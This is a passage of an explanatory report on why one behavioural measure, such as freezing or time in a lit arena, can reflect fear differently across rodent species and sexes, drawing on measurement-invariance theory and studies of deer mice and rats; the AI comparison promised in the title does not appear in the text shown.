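# Why One Behavioral Measure Means Different Things in Different Species, and Whether One Test Can Compare Language Models

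## What a behavioral test score is taken to show

In a behavioral test, researchers put a subject in a fixed situation, record something it does, and treat the record as evidence of a state or trait they can't observe directly. Psychologists have run such tests on animals since at least the 1930s, mostly on rats and mice, and have mostly compared groups within one species: a drugged group with an undrugged one, or a mutant strain with its normal littermates. Comparing two species with the same test is harder to defend. The same empty box may present a mouse and a hen with different problems, and forty seconds without moving may come from fear in one animal and from something else in the other. A related difficulty arises when researchers give the same questionnaire or simulated scenario to language models that different companies trained in different ways, and then compare the scores.

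In this report, a measure is the behavior that an experimenter records and scores, such as the number of seconds an animal spends freezing (holding still). A construct is the state or trait that the experimenter takes the score to show, such as fear. The seconds are easy to count, but the claim that the animal was afraid during them needs its own support.

### The open-field test and the light/dark test

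The open-field test dates to the early 1930s, when the psychologist Calvin Hall put rats in an unfamiliar enclosure and used their defecation as a measure of timidity. *The Open-Field Test* (Walsh and Cummins, 1976) describes the basic apparatus as a novel open space surrounded by a wall that prevents escape. *Measuring Anxiety-Like Behaviors in Rodent Models of Traumatic Brain Injury* (Tucker and McCabe, 2021) describes a present-day version in which the experimenter places one animal in the middle of a bare round or square arena, for example 40 cm across for a mouse and 1 m for a rat, and leaves it there for two minutes to an hour. The usual scores are the distance the animal travels, how often it rears up on its hind legs, how long it freezes, how many droppings it leaves, and what share of the time it spends in a central zone.

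Rats and mice typically keep to the edge of the arena, a habit called thigmotaxis or wall-hugging. Most researchers now treat wall-hugging as a sign of anxiety and more time in the center as a sign of less anxiety. This interpretation is so routine that a paper can state it in the methods section without defending it. For example, *The underlying mechanism of scorpion venom peptide BmK AS*, a study of epileptic seizures, used a 42 cm box with a 20 cm central square and treated a short stay in the square as a validated index of anxiety.

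In the light/dark test, an animal can move between two compartments. In Tucker and McCabe's description, about two thirds of the box is open and brightly lit, at around 400 lux (roughly office lighting), and the rest is dark and covered. The mouse starts in the lit part and moves freely for ten minutes while the experimenter records the time spent in each part and the number of crossings. *Light/dark Transition Test for Mice* (2006), a filmed protocol from Kyoto, describes a variant in which the mouse starts on the dark side. The cage measures 21 by 42 by 25 cm and has two equal halves, one at 390 lux and one at 2 lux, joined by an opening 3 cm high and 5 cm wide. In this version, 795 mice of a common laboratory strain took an average of about 65 seconds to enter the light for the first time. After that, they spent an average of about 216 seconds in the light and 316 in the dark.

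Researchers read these numbers as fear or anxiety because both tests set a rodent's urge to explore new places against its inborn aversion to open, bright ones. *Construct validity of behavioral models of anxiety* (Maximino, Marques de Brito and Gouveia, 2010) gives an evolutionary reason for this conflict. A small animal has to leave cover to find food and mates, but predators may catch it when it does, so natural selection favored animals that are wary of potentially risky places. The time a mouse spends in the light reflects a compromise between curiosity and caution, and a more anxious mouse should spend less time there. As further evidence, Tucker and McCabe cite a literature review which found that anti-anxiety drugs lengthen the time mice spend in the lit compartment, and that larger doses do so consistently.

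Strictly, fear and anxiety are different constructs. Maximino and colleagues follow a theory that associates fear with leaving a dangerous situation and anxiety with entering one. Under this theory, an animal that flees a predator is afraid, while one that hesitates at the edge of a lit space is anxious. Much of the rodent literature does not separate the two. The distinction makes little difference to the argument below.

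### From the score to the trait

*Light/dark Transition Test for Mice* draws two conclusions from the fact that its 795 mice spent less time in the light than in the dark: that the strain tends to avoid the light, and that time in the light is a good index of anxiety-like behavior. The numbers support the avoidance. By themselves they do not support the index, because a perfectly calm mouse with a taste for dim corners would divide its ten minutes in much the same way. (Researchers who write "anxiety-like" rather than "anxious" are conceding some of this gap.)

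A researcher can conclude that the group that froze longer was more afraid only if three premises hold. The animals must perceive the situation as dangerous, as the experimenter intended. Fear, rather than something else, must cause the freezing. And a given amount of fear must produce the same amount of freezing in every group compared.

An animal may not perceive a test situation as the experimenter intends. Walsh and Cummins point out that in a maze study, the experimenter hopes the animal will get used to everything except the one stimulus under study. In the open field, the whole situation is the stimulus, including the removal from the home cage, the journey to the arena and whatever the animal remembers from earlier trials. The experimenter may not notice some of these influences. In one experiment that Walsh and Cummins report, rats spent more time on the side of the arena nearest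 the caretaker who had reared them than on the side where a stranger stood, and they relied on smell, not sight. Albino rodents also react more strongly to light than pigmented ones, so the same light-meter reading can amount to a different brightness for each. Careful experimenters take precautions against unintended influences. In the Kyoto protocol, for example, the door opens only three seconds after the camera detects the mouse in the dark half, because a mouse that could run straight into the light might be escaping from the human hand.

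Maximino and colleagues borrow a strict definition of construct validity, under which a test is a valid measure of anxiety if anxiety exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. One way to check is to change anxiety with a drug and see whether the score changes. The light/dark test does fairly well on this check. The open field test does worse. Tucker and McCabe report that common anti-anxiety drugs do not increase the time animals spend in the center, and they repeat the criticism that the test cannot separate anxiety from exploration or locomotion. *Reliability of common mouse behavioural tests of anxiety*, a preregistered review, pooled 814 studies of 25 anti-anxiety compounds and found that only two of 17 common measures reliably detected the drugs' effects. Most of the measures may track anxiety badly, or drugs that relieve anxious patients may do little for a healthy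 mouse that sensibly avoids bright open floors. The review's count does not settle which explanation is right, but it is a reason for caution about basing a comparison on a single measure.

Another check is to compare two tests meant to measure the same construct, and they often disagree. Tucker and McCabe describe mice with severe brain injuries that stayed near the walls of an open field more than uninjured mice did, for up to three weeks, which would suggest greater anxiety. At the same time points, however, these mice spent longer in the exposed, brighter parts of the light/dark box and of a raised circular maze, which would suggest the opposite. The Kyoto laboratory found a similar conflict in mice that lacked the enzyme calcineurin in the forebrain. They avoided the bright chamber more than normal mice did, but avoided the open arms of a raised maze less. The researchers concluded that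 the two tests probably measure different kinds of anxiety, one about bright spaces and the other about open ones, and they mention an unpublished analysis of more than 3,000 mice that also suggests this.

Freezing is ambiguous in an even more basic way, because a sleeping animal also keeps still. Walsh and Cummins collect reports of dogs and rats that apparently fell asleep during open-field tests. An observer can usually tell the two states apart, because a frightened animal stops abruptly, with rigid muscles and wide-open eyes, while a drowsy one slows down gradually, relaxes and shuts its eyes. Software that registers only the absence of movement would score both as freezing.

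All of these doubts arise within a single species, often within a single strain. Comparing species casts the most doubt on the remaining premise, that fear produces the behavior equally in every group.

### Measurement invariance

The fullest treatment of that premise comes from survey research, where the groups are usually countries. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of attitudes toward immigration in Germany and the United States. If Germans score higher on a questionnaire, their attitudes may differ from Americans', or they may hold the same attitudes but use the rating scale differently. Measurement invariance rules out the second possibility. It means that a score relates to the construct in the same way in every group, even if the groups score differently.

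In its simplest form the relation is a straight line:

x = a + b·t + error

Here x is the score and t is the true amount of the construct. The loading b is how much the score rises when t rises by one unit, and the intercept a is the expected score when t is zero. The error term is everything else that raises or lowers an individual's score, and it averages out over many individuals. Each group has its own fixed a and b, and a fair comparison of scores between groups depends on these values matching.

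Survey researchers distinguish three levels, each of which adds a requirement to the one before.

Configural invariance requires only that the same set of measures reflects the same construct in every group. If measures of fear meet this requirement, they can be called measures of fear in both groups, but this alone does not permit any numerical comparison. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains, for a depression questionnaire, that when configural invariance fails, either the groups differ in the construct behind the answers or different items reflect it.

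Metric invariance adds the requirement that b is equal across groups, so one more unit of the construct adds the same amount to the score in every group. Researchers can then compare changes and relationships, such as whether a treatment lowers the construct equally in two groups, but they cannot yet compare averages.

Scalar invariance also requires the intercept a to be equal across groups. A higher average score then means a higher average amount of the construct, so a researcher can rank the groups.

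An invented example shows the problem with having only configural invariance. Freezing tracks fear in two species, so configural invariance holds, but at fear level t, species A freezes for 10 + 4t seconds and species B for 30 + t seconds, ignoring the error term.

| True fear, the same in both species (t) | Freezing in species A | Freezing in species B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 s | 32 s |
| 5 | 30 s | 35 s |
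| 8 | 42 s | 38 s |

When both species have a fear of 5, species B freezes for 35 seconds and species A for 30, so species B appears more afraid. When both have a fear of 8, species A appears more afraid because it freezes for 42 seconds and species B for 38. Equal fear gives equal scores only at about 6.7, where the lines cross. A researcher can just as easily make the reverse error and call the species equally afraid because both freeze for 34 seconds, although the fear is 6 in species A and 4 in species B.

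A drug trial on these animals would also mislead. Suppose a drug lowers fear by 2 units in both species. Freezing drops by 8 seconds in A and by 2 seconds in B, so the drug looks four times as effective in A. If B's line were 30 + 4t, with the same slope as A's, the test would have metric invariance. Freezing would drop by 8 seconds in both species, and drug effects could be compared. The test would still lack scalar invariance, because B would freeze for 20 seconds longer than A at every level of fear, so freezing times could not be used to rank the species by fear.

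Anyone who knew the two lines could convert the scores back to fear, and 42 seconds in A and 38 in B would both give a fear of 8. But nobody observes t, so a study that records only freezing has one average score and three unknowns for each species. Survey researchers get around this by asking several questions about one construct. They fit a statistical model in which each country has its own values of a and b, then require b to be equal across countries, then a as well, and measure how much worse the model fits at each step. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a common rule of thumb that a drop of more than about 0.01 in one index of fit counts against invariance.

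Few psychologists test for measurement invariance even where it is feasible. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) reports that studies rarely include such tests and describe them poorly, and that violations are frequent. Testing is harder with animals because it requires several measures that reflect the same construct in both species, and the standard list of measures does not carry over from one species to another. Walsh and Cummins describe a study of cats in the open field. The cats did not defecate, so Hall's original measure could not be used, and they paced back and forth near the door with no apparent intent to explore. The experimenters proposed counting cries instead, for both cats and domestic fowl. Cries may be a better sign of distress in cats, but the number of times a cat cries cannot be compared on the same scale as the number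 of droppings a rat leaves.

Maximino and colleagues argue that there is no good reason to expect one condition to look the same in different species. They add that researchers who use animals as models of human anxiety usually assume, without checking, that the trait is homologous, meaning that both species inherited it from a common ancestor. Even if the researchers are right, a and b can still differ, because two species can inherit the same fear and express it at different rates.

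### Four ways in which the inference fails between species

The following grouping of failures is this report's own, not an established classification. A single pair of species may show more than one of these failures.

One possibility is a shifted threshold. Both species feel fear and express it by the same behaviors, but the point at which one behavior gives way to another lies elsewhere. In the theory that Maximino and colleagues adopt, the form of a defense depends on how close and intense the danger seems: an animal motivated to avoid a danger attacks when the danger is very near, freezes or flees at middling distances and carries on as normal when it is remote. Two species may draw these boundaries in different places, as two kinds of deer mice appear to do when a dark shape looms overhead. At the same level of fear one animal is then already running while the other still freezes, and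 the one that freezes longer is no more afraid. In the equation this appears, roughly, as a difference in a. (A switch from freezing to fleeing is not really a straight line, so the equation is only an approximation here.)

The sign of b is reversed when b is positive in one species and negative in the other. Distance traveled is a likely example. Fear makes some species freeze and others run around the arena, so a researcher who scores little movement as fear will rank individuals of the second kind in reverse order. The sign can also reverse within one species. Walsh and Cummins cite a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many measures, in which walking around the open field went with higher emotionality on the first day of testing and lower emotionality on later days. If the sign can change between days within a species, it could presumably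 also differ between species that evolved separately.

The same movement may also reflect different constructs in different species. For fear, b is then zero in one of the species, and that species' score varies with something else. Blind cavefish, which apparently follow walls to find their way around, may be one example, and the pacing cats may be another. Configural invariance then fails, so rescaling one species' seconds cannot make them comparable to the other's as a measure of fear.

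The last failure is an added construct. Fear does drive the behavior in both species, but in one of them something else drives it as well, and the line needs another term:

x = a + b·t + c·u + error

Let u stand for distress at being alone, and c for how strongly that distress affects the score. Suppose two invented species both freeze for 10 + 4t seconds, where t is fear, plus any time added by distress. Both have a fear of 5. The solitary species freezes for 30 seconds. The social species, tested alone as the procedure requires, freezes for 45 because distress adds 15 seconds (cu = 15). A researcher who ignores the distress would calculate a fear of 8.75, which is 75% above the true value.

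Average scores cannot show which of these errors has occurred. If every animal in the social species is equally lonely, the extra 15 seconds cannot be distinguished from a higher *a*, so an added construct and a shifted threshold have the same effect on the average. To separate them, an experimenter has to change one suspected cause while holding the other constant, for instance by giving the animal a companion without changing the threat, and then check whether the 15 seconds disappear.

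## Freezing and fleeing as signs of fear

### Why freezing became the standard score

Freezing became the usual measure of fear in rats and mice through a procedure called fear conditioning. The experimenter plays a tone, gives the animal a brief electric shock through the floor as the tone ends, and repeats the pairing several times. Later the experimenter plays the tone alone. An animal that has learned the connection freezes, and its score for learned fear is the share of the tone it spends frozen. Trott, Hoffman and colleagues (2022) write in *Conditional and unconditional components of aversively motivated freezing, flight and darting* that fear conditioning studies have, over the last four decades, relied on freezing more than on any other response.

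Freezing is convenient to score. It is inborn, so it needs no training, and it tends to fill the whole interval before the expected shock, while a jump is over in a moment. Software can detect it by comparing successive video frames and counting any stretch of a second or more in which almost nothing changes. Freezing also makes sense as a defense for a small animal that has seen a predator, because movement often triggers an attack. Early researchers called the behavior crouching. *Freeze for action*, a review of freezing in animals and humans, reports that the heart slows during freezing.

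Gruene, Flick and colleagues (2015) point out in *Sexually divergent expression of active and passive conditioned fear responses in rats* that a researcher who scores only freezing assumes that any moving animal is unafraid.

### Defense reactions and the distance of the predator

In *Species-specific defense reactions and avoidance learning* (1970), the psychologist Robert Bolles discussed experiments in which an animal can prevent a shock by responding in time. He proposed that fear restricts an animal to a small set of inborn defenses, which he called species-specific defense reactions, and suppresses more flexible voluntary behavior. In rats and mice, the set includes both freezing and fleeing. If species have different sets, or use the same set differently, no single reaction can serve as the sign of fear in all of them.

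Bolles's idea still needs a rule for when an animal uses each defense. The best-known rule comes from Michael Fanselow and Laurie Lester, who in the 1980s described a predatory imminence continuum, a scale of how close an animal is to being caught. *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals* summarizes an earlier account by Ratner, in which prey freezes when it detects a distant threat, flees as the predator approaches, and struggles if caught. Fanselow and Lester built on this account by replacing physical distance with the prey's own estimate of the danger, including how soon the predator could reach it.

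Their scale has three stages. Before it encounters a predator, an animal foraging away from its nest explores cautiously, stretches forward to investigate, and eats larger meals so that it spends less time exposed. Once it detects a predator, it freezes. When the predator makes contact or is about to, the animal flees vigorously. *Adaptation of Threat Responses Within the Negative Valence Framework* matches the three stages to anxiety, fear and panic.

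The account also explains why conditioning experiments produce so much freezing. The animal freezes at the tone because the tone stands in for the first sight of a predator, and it runs and jumps at the shock, which stands in for the predator's bite.

On this account, animals freeze most at intermediate levels of threat, which makes freezing hard to use as a measure of fear. As danger increases, freezing first rises, then falls as the animal starts to run. An animal with a freezing score of zero may have noticed nothing, or it may be fleeing. The level of threat at which flight takes over, the escape threshold, may also differ between species.

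### Two deer mice under the same looming disc

In *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*, Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility on two sister species of deer mice, which are small North American rodents. *Peromyscus maniculatus*, called the prairie mouse here, lives under dense vegetation. *Peromyscus polionotus*, the oldfield mouse, lives in fields with little or no plant cover. All the mice were descended from wild mice but born in the laboratory, so none had learned its defenses from encounters with hawks or owls.

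The arena measured 45 by 30 cm, with a monitor as its ceiling and a hut in one corner where a mouse could hide. The mouse had ten minutes to get used to the arena. After that, the experimenter started the stimulus when the mouse left the walls and headed for the center. In the first experiment, a small black disc drifted across the monitor like a bird searching for prey. It then stopped in the middle and quickly expanded (the looming stimulus), as a diving bird would appear to from below.

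Both species slowed down and mostly kept still while the disc drifted. When it expanded, prairie mice ran, often toward the hut, but oldfield mice tended to stay where they were. A third species, the white-footed mouse (*Peromyscus leucopus*), also ran. It shares much of the prairie mouse's range and is less closely related to the other two than they are to each other. All three species had behaved alike before the disc appeared. Baier and colleagues infer that running is the older response and that it changed in the ancestors of the oldfield mouse.

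The researchers then varied the intensity of the threat by changing the disc's contrast with the gray background, from a faint 32% to 100%, where the disc was black. Each mouse saw five expansions in a row. Using speed alone, the researchers counted a mouse as escaping if it reached about 56 cm per second in any direction, and as freezing if it stayed below about 3 cm per second for at least 0.4 seconds outside the hut. They could count the same mouse as doing both.

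At 32% contrast, most mice of both species froze (16 of 27 prairie mice and 28 of 41 oldfield mice), and a minority escaped. The table shows how escapes changed with contrast, and what a researcher who assumed that more of a behavior meant more fear would conclude from each measure alone.

| Contrast | Prairie mice that escaped | Oldfield mice that escaped | Conclusion from freezing alone | Conclusion from escape alone |
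|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 10 of 27 (37%) | 12 of 41 (29%) | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| 72% | 24 of 25 (96%) | 6 of 28 (21%) | Oldfield mice are more afraid | Prairie mice are more afraid |
| 100% | 25 of 27 (93%) | 22 of 32 (69%) | Oldfield mice are more afraid | No significant difference |

At 72% contrast, the two researchers would reach opposite conclusions from the same mice, though both would have counted correctly. A mouse that runs at once has little time left to freeze, so the species that runs more will tend to freeze less. Running more and freezing more therefore can't both be signs that one species is more afraid than the other.

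Freezing alone would be a misleading measure of fear even in a study of only prairie mice. The mice froze less as the disc grew darker, which would suggest that a more visible attacker frightened them less.

At full contrast, the difference in the number of escapes falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052), so a researcher who counted only escapes might report that the two species are equally afraid. But oldfield mice started to run later, and 73% of those that eventually escaped had frozen first. Oldfield mice therefore have both defenses and use them in the order that Fanselow and Lester's account predicts, but they switch later. Baier and colleagues estimate that prairie mice switch from freezing to escape at roughly half the threat intensity that oldfield mice need.

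(The percentages for oldfield mice don't rise smoothly. Slightly fewer escaped at 72% than at 32%, which with groups this small is probably chance.)

The size of the gap between the species depends partly on the stimulus. The researchers chose the disc's expansion speed because it produced the largest difference between the species in preliminary tests. When the disc expanded twice as fast, the difference shrank. A laboratory that had started with the faster disc might have reported that the two species were fairly similar.

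### Without the hut, and with a sound

Prairie mice escaped more often than oldfield mice even without a hut to run to, so the difference probably doesn't arise because only prairie mice see the hut as a refuge. Baier and colleagues tested new groups with a single expansion of the black disc, with the hut open or closed off. With the hut open, 21 of 28 prairie mice and 6 of 26 oldfield mice escaped. With it closed off, 17 of 23 prairie mice and 1 of 20 oldfield mice did. The prairie mice ran about as often without the hut, although ordinary laboratory mice tend to freeze when there is no refuge.

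The hut may still matter to the oldfield mice. Their escape rate dropped from 23% to 5% when it was closed, though the difference was only a few animals. Among mice that ran from the black disc in the contrast experiment, about 64% of the oldfield mice ended up in the hut, compared with 28% of the prairie mice. Baier and colleagues suggest that oldfield mice run mainly to reach shelter.

They also replaced the disc with a sound that rodents find unpleasant, a tone that rises from the upper edge of human hearing to beyond it. Of 24 prairie mice, 12 escaped and 5 froze. Of 19 oldfield mice, 1 escaped and 15 froze. The sound was a weaker stimulus overall, but the two species differed in the same way as they had with the disc, which suggests that the difference does not lie in their eyes.

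### Threshold or detection

Baier and colleagues checked whether poor eyesight, the simplest explanation, could account for the visual results. A mouse that barely notices the disc has no reason to run from it, and more prairie mice than oldfield mice reacted visibly to the first expansion. The species still differed in escape when the analysis included only mice that two independent observers agreed had reacted.

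They then recorded from neurons in the upper layers of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives signals from the eyes and helps turn them into movements. These neurons responded similarly to changes in contrast in both species. The recordings come from only a few animals, but together with the sound test they make it unlikely that oldfield mice detect the threat less well.

The species differed at the next step, in the dorsal periaqueductal gray (dPAG), a midbrain region that receives input from the deep layers of the superior colliculus. In laboratory mice, excitatory neurons in the dPAG determine when an escape begins and how vigorous it is (Stempel, Evans and colleagues, 2024, *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape*).

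Baier and colleagues first looked for FOS, a protein that builds up in recently active neurons, in mice that had watched the disc expand 125 times. The part of the deep superior colliculus that handles the upper visual field was about equally active in both species. The dPAG had about 1.5 times as many active cells in prairie mice as in oldfield mice. Prairie mice ran faster and more often, which could by itself have produced more activity, but the difference remained when the researchers compared animals that had run at the same speed.

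In single-neuron recordings during spontaneous escapes, with no disc on the monitor, dPAG activity rose and fell with running speed in prairie mice but had almost no relation to speed in oldfield mice.

Such a correlation could mean that the dPAG drives running or merely reflects it, so the researchers also switched the neurons on and off. To switch them on, they used a virus to give the neurons a light-sensitive protein, then shone blue light into the region for one second while the mouse walked around a small round arena. Compared with untreated controls of their own species, prairie mice sped up in more trials and oldfield mice slowed down in more trials. Stronger light made the prairie mice accelerate harder but did not make the oldfield mice run.

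The stimulation test has limits, some of which the researchers point out. Light makes many neurons fire together, which a real threat probably does not do, and the arena left little room to run. There were only 7 stimulated prairie mice and 8 oldfield mice, and the prairie mice's increase in acceleration was barely significant.

The researchers switched the neurons off by giving them an engineered receptor and then injecting a drug that silences cells carrying it. Prairie mice treated this way escaped from the black disc later, and their timing was no longer distinguishable from that of oldfield mice. Silencing the dPAG hardly changed how much either species froze, and both could still escape eventually. The dPAG therefore seems to let prairie mice escape early, at low levels of threat, while some other pathway supports the later escape that both species have.

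In slices of brain tissue, dPAG neurons from the two species were about equally excitable. Baier and colleagues therefore propose that evolution has strengthened an input that inhibits these neurons in oldfield mice. They have not identified the input and do not rule out further differences downstream.

This is the clearest case of a shifted threshold, one of the ways a comparison between species can fail. Both species share the same repertoire of defensive behaviors. *Ambient Light Impacts Innate Behaviors of New-World and Old-World Mice*, a separate study of the same two species of deer mice and of laboratory mice, also found a similar set of defensive behaviors in all three.

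### What the mice may have felt

None of these experiments measured what the two species felt, and their behavior fits at least two explanations. Both species may be equally afraid of the disc, with the oldfield mouse needing more fear before it runs. Or the disc may frighten the oldfield mouse less, and it freezes because its fear is still mild.

The brain data somewhat favor the first account. Visual signals about the disc look similar in both species, and the difference appears in a region that helps start escapes. The light experiment is probably the best evidence, because the light bypasses any judgment about the disc and the two species still move differently. If oldfield mice differed only in finding the disc less alarming, direct stimulation should have made them run too.

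But the dPAG may do more than start movements. *Induction of flight via midbrain projections to the cuneiform nucleus* cites reports that electrically stimulating the dPAG in humans causes intense fear and a sense of being chased. If dPAG activity also contributes to fear in mice, then a species whose dPAG responds less to the disc might also feel less panic. The experiments cannot distinguish a weaker feeling of panic from a weaker signal to run.

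Labeling the stages does not help either. Under Fanselow and Lester's scheme, one could say that at 72% contrast most prairie mice are in a state of panic and most oldfield mice in a state of fear. But the only evidence for this would be that the prairie mice ran and the oldfield mice froze, and the question was whether running and freezing show different states in the two species. According to *The ecology of human fear*, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux has proposed that researchers avoid this kind of confusion by using the term "threat-induced defensive reactions" for behavior and bodily responses, and keeping those separate from conscious feelings. In his terms, Baier and colleagues have explained a difference in defensive reactions.

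Baier and colleagues' evolutionary explanation is also tentative. In dense cover a mouse may survive by dashing to a refuge, while in an open field it may escape notice by staying still, because any movement there is conspicuous. If so, freezing in the oldfield mouse is closer to camouflage than to a measure of its fear. This explanation fits the habitats, but they did not measure whether freezing saves oldfield mice from predators.

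### Darting in rats

A similar problem can arise between the sexes of one species. Most fear conditioning studies have used only males. The few that compared the sexes gave mixed results but more often found that females froze less, which researchers would ordinarily interpret as weaker learning. Gruene and colleagues suspected that some females were showing fear in a way that a freezing score does not measure.

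The researchers tested 56 male and 58 female rats. On the first day, each rat heard five 30-second tones alone and then seven tones that ended in a half-second shock. On the second day it heard 20 tones without shocks, and on the third day three more. This procedure, called extinction, normally makes conditioned fear fade. The researchers measured freezing and also counted darts, defined as rapid movements across the chamber at 23.5 cm per second or more. They classified a rat as a darter if it darted at least once during the last five tones paired with shock.

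More than 40% of the females were darters, compared with about 10% of the males. Female darters froze less during conditioning than other females. They had been no more active before the first shock, so they weren't simply restless. Their darts became more frequent as the pairings went on and then declined during extinction, as a learned response would. Gruene and colleagues concluded that a female rat with a low freezing score could be expressing her fear by darting, and that researchers could mistake her for a poor learner. In *To freeze or not to freeze*, a commentary on the study, Bangasser (2015) adds that researchers have validated many tests of fear and anxiety only in male rodents.

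Trott and colleagues, including Fanselow, dispute that darting is a learned response. Their main objection is that Gruene and colleagues had no control animals that received shocks not paired with the sound. Without such a control, an experimenter can't tell whether a response grows during training because the animal has connected the sound with the shock or because the shocks have made it jumpier in general (sensitization). A response that grows through sensitization may then fade as the animal gets used to the sound (habituation).

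Trott and colleagues ran such controls in 120 mice, mostly using a burst of white noise as the signal. In one experiment, some mice received shocks paired with the noise, some received the same shocks without any sound, and some received neither. All of them then heard the noise. The mice that had been shocked but had never heard the noise showed the strongest burst of activity. The mice that had learned to associate the noise with the shock froze the most and burst into motion less. Prior exposure to the noise also reduced darting in mice that received shocks alone. Trott and colleagues conclude that a frightened animal freezes until something changes suddenly, and then bolts.

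Their conclusion doesn't apply straightforwardly to rats. The mice usually bolted as the noise began, whereas the rats tended to dart later, about 7 to 10 seconds into a 30-second tone. Trott and colleagues suggest that rats may instead be running to a wall or corner because it is a better place to freeze. In that case, darting would be part of freezing rather than a competing response.

Darting probably has a learned component as well as an unlearned one. In one of Trott and colleagues' own experiments, mice that received paired noise and shock darted more during training than mice that received them unpaired. *Contributions of associative and non-associative learning to the dynamics of defensive ethograms*, a later study of the same question, reports that pairing contributed significantly to the most intense responses, such as escape jumping. The size of each component seems to depend on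 the sound, the animal's past exposure to it and perhaps the species.

For measuring fear, though, whether a dart is learned matters less than whether the animal is afraid when it darts. An unlearned dart can still be a sign of fear. In Trott and colleagues' account, the sudden noise sets off a burst because the mouse is already afraid of the place where it received shocks. The dart would then be poor evidence that the mouse has learned about the noise but fairly good evidence that it is frightened, so a researcher would be wrong to treat a darting mouse as calm.

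Studies have not found the sex difference in darting consistently. *Sounding the Alarm*, a 2022 study of rats, again found more darters among females, but the number of darters did not change significantly with shock intensity. This is some evidence against the idea that females dart more because they have a lower threshold for escape, since stronger shocks should then have made more animals dart. Trott and colleagues found no reliable sex difference in mice. *Effects of sex and retention interval on the retrieval and extinction* found only one dart in rats during tests of fear memory.

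Even without darting, whether male rats seem more afraid than females can depend on the measure. Russo and Parsons (2021), in *Behavioral Expression of Contextual Fear in Male and Female Rats*, trained rats of both sexes to fear a particular chamber. When the rats returned to it, the males froze more than the females. The males also defecated more, which was Hall's original sign of timidity. But the sexes did not differ in fear-potentiated startle, which is how much harder an animal flinches at a loud noise when it is frightened.

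## Bright arenas for nocturnal, diurnal and camouflaged animals

The deer mice faced a simulated predator. An open field or a light/dark box contains no such threat, so any fear has to come from the openness and light of the place itself. In *Differential effects of exposure to low-light or high-light open-field*, Bouwknecht, Spiga and colleagues (2007) give the usual reason for expecting light to frighten laboratory rodents, that rats and mice are nocturnal and tend to avoid brightly lit places. Presumably they avoid them because predators can see them more easily there.

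Most mammals are active at night. Yan, Smale and Nunez (2018), in *Circadian and photic modulation of daily rhythms in diurnal mammals*, trace this habit to the earliest mammals, which probably restricted themselves to the night to escape day-active dinosaurs. Some lineages later returned to the daytime and now normally find food in the light. A researcher who scores fear in a lit arena therefore assumes that the species being tested treats light as a sign of danger.

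Even in rats, the effect of light on the score can have more than one cause. Bouwknecht and colleagues placed 16 male rats one at a time in a 90 cm square arena for 15 minutes, half in dim light (8–13 lux) and half in bright light (400–500 lux). The rats in bright light moved less and spent 85% of their time in the corners, compared with 63% in dim light. Five of the eight rats in dim light entered the innermost part of the arena, but none of those in bright light did. They conclude that bright light made the rats more anxious.

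Bouwknecht and colleagues had also expected bright light to activate serotonin-producing neurons in the middle and rear of the dorsal raphe nucleus, a brainstem region where anxiety-inducing drugs have this effect. Instead, activation of these neurons increased only slightly, and only further forward, in a part whose fibers run to areas involved in movement. They suggest that the arena was too mild a stimulus, which may well be right. But the tests took place in the morning, when nocturnal animals normally rest, and a rat resting in a corner scores much the same as one hiding there.

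### Masking

Light changes how much an animal moves in two ways. It sets the internal clock that produces the daily rhythm of activity and rest, and it acts directly, within minutes, independently of the clock. Biologists call the direct effect masking. Yan and colleagues report that masking by light generally makes day-active mammals more active and nocturnal mammals less active.

The main example is the Nile grass rat, a day-active African rodent in the same family as the laboratory mouse. In one comparison, researchers turned on the light for an hour, starting two hours into the night. The mice became less active, while the grass rats became more active. In a later experiment with the same timing, the grass rats' activity rose about fivefold.

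Other species follow the same pattern. *PACAP-Deficient Mice Exhibit Light Parameter–Dependent Abnormalities on Nonvisual Photoreception* reports that normal mice cut their activity by more than half during the first hour of a light pulse at night, at every brightness tested. In *Alteration of Daily and Circadian Rhythms following Dopamine Depletion*, day-active monkeys lived in a room where light and darkness alternated every hour. They did about 73% of their moving in the light, compared with the 50% expected if light made no difference.

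The rule has an exception at low light levels. According to *The Effects of Light and the Circadian System on Rhythmic Brain Function*, nocturnal animals move more in dim light than in complete darkness, presumably because they are more confident when they can see a little. So dim and dark arenas are not interchangeable baselines for a mouse.

Masking seems to depend on how the brain processes signals from the eyes, and a brain lesion can reverse it. In *Lesions of the Intergeniculate Leaflet Lead to a Reorganization in Circadian Regulation*, Gall, Smale and colleagues (2013) destroyed the intergeniculate leaflet, a small region that receives direct input from the eyes, in 20 grass rats and performed a sham operation on eight others. An hour of light at night made the sham-operated rats more active and the lesioned rats less active, which is how mice would respond. The lesioned rats also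 became mainly night-active. The lesions damaged some neighboring tissue, and the study recorded only general activity, so the rats' anxiety could have changed too. However, a changed response to light is enough to explain why the lesioned rats moved less.

Some evidence suggests that light's calming and stressful effects are separate in mice. Yan and colleagues cite an experiment in which green light put mice to sleep, while blue light raised their levels of the stress hormone corticosterone. White light contains both colors, so a mouse that sits still in a white-lit arena might be drowsy, stressed or both.

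An invented example shows how this affects a comparison between species. Suppose that in dim light, a nocturnal and a day-active rodent both travel 40 − 2t meters in an open field, where t is anxiety. Through masking alone, bright light reduces the distance by 6 meters in the nocturnal species and increases it by 6 in the day-active one. Anxiety stays at 5 in both animals.

| | Nocturnal species | Day-active species |
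|---|---|---|
| True anxiety | 5 | 5 |
| Distance in the dim arena | 30 m | 30 m |
| Distance in the bright arena | 24 m | 36 m |
| Anxiety calculated from the bright arena | 8 | 2 |

A researcher who used only the bright arena and ignored masking would report that the nocturnal species was four times as anxious. The error comes from an added construct, which here shifts the two species' scores in opposite directions. Measuring time in the center would not necessarily avoid this error, since an animal that rests because of the light is likely to do so at the edge.

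The size of the error in real tests is uncertain. Researchers have measured masking over an hour or two, mostly in the animal's own cage, while many open-field tests last five or ten minutes in a strange place. Yan and colleagues also think that a sudden light probably causes a brief stress response in both nocturnal and diurnal small rodents. So a mouse and a grass rat may behave more alike in the first minutes of a test than their masking responses suggest, and may differ more as the test goes on.

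### Degus and grass rats in tests built for mice

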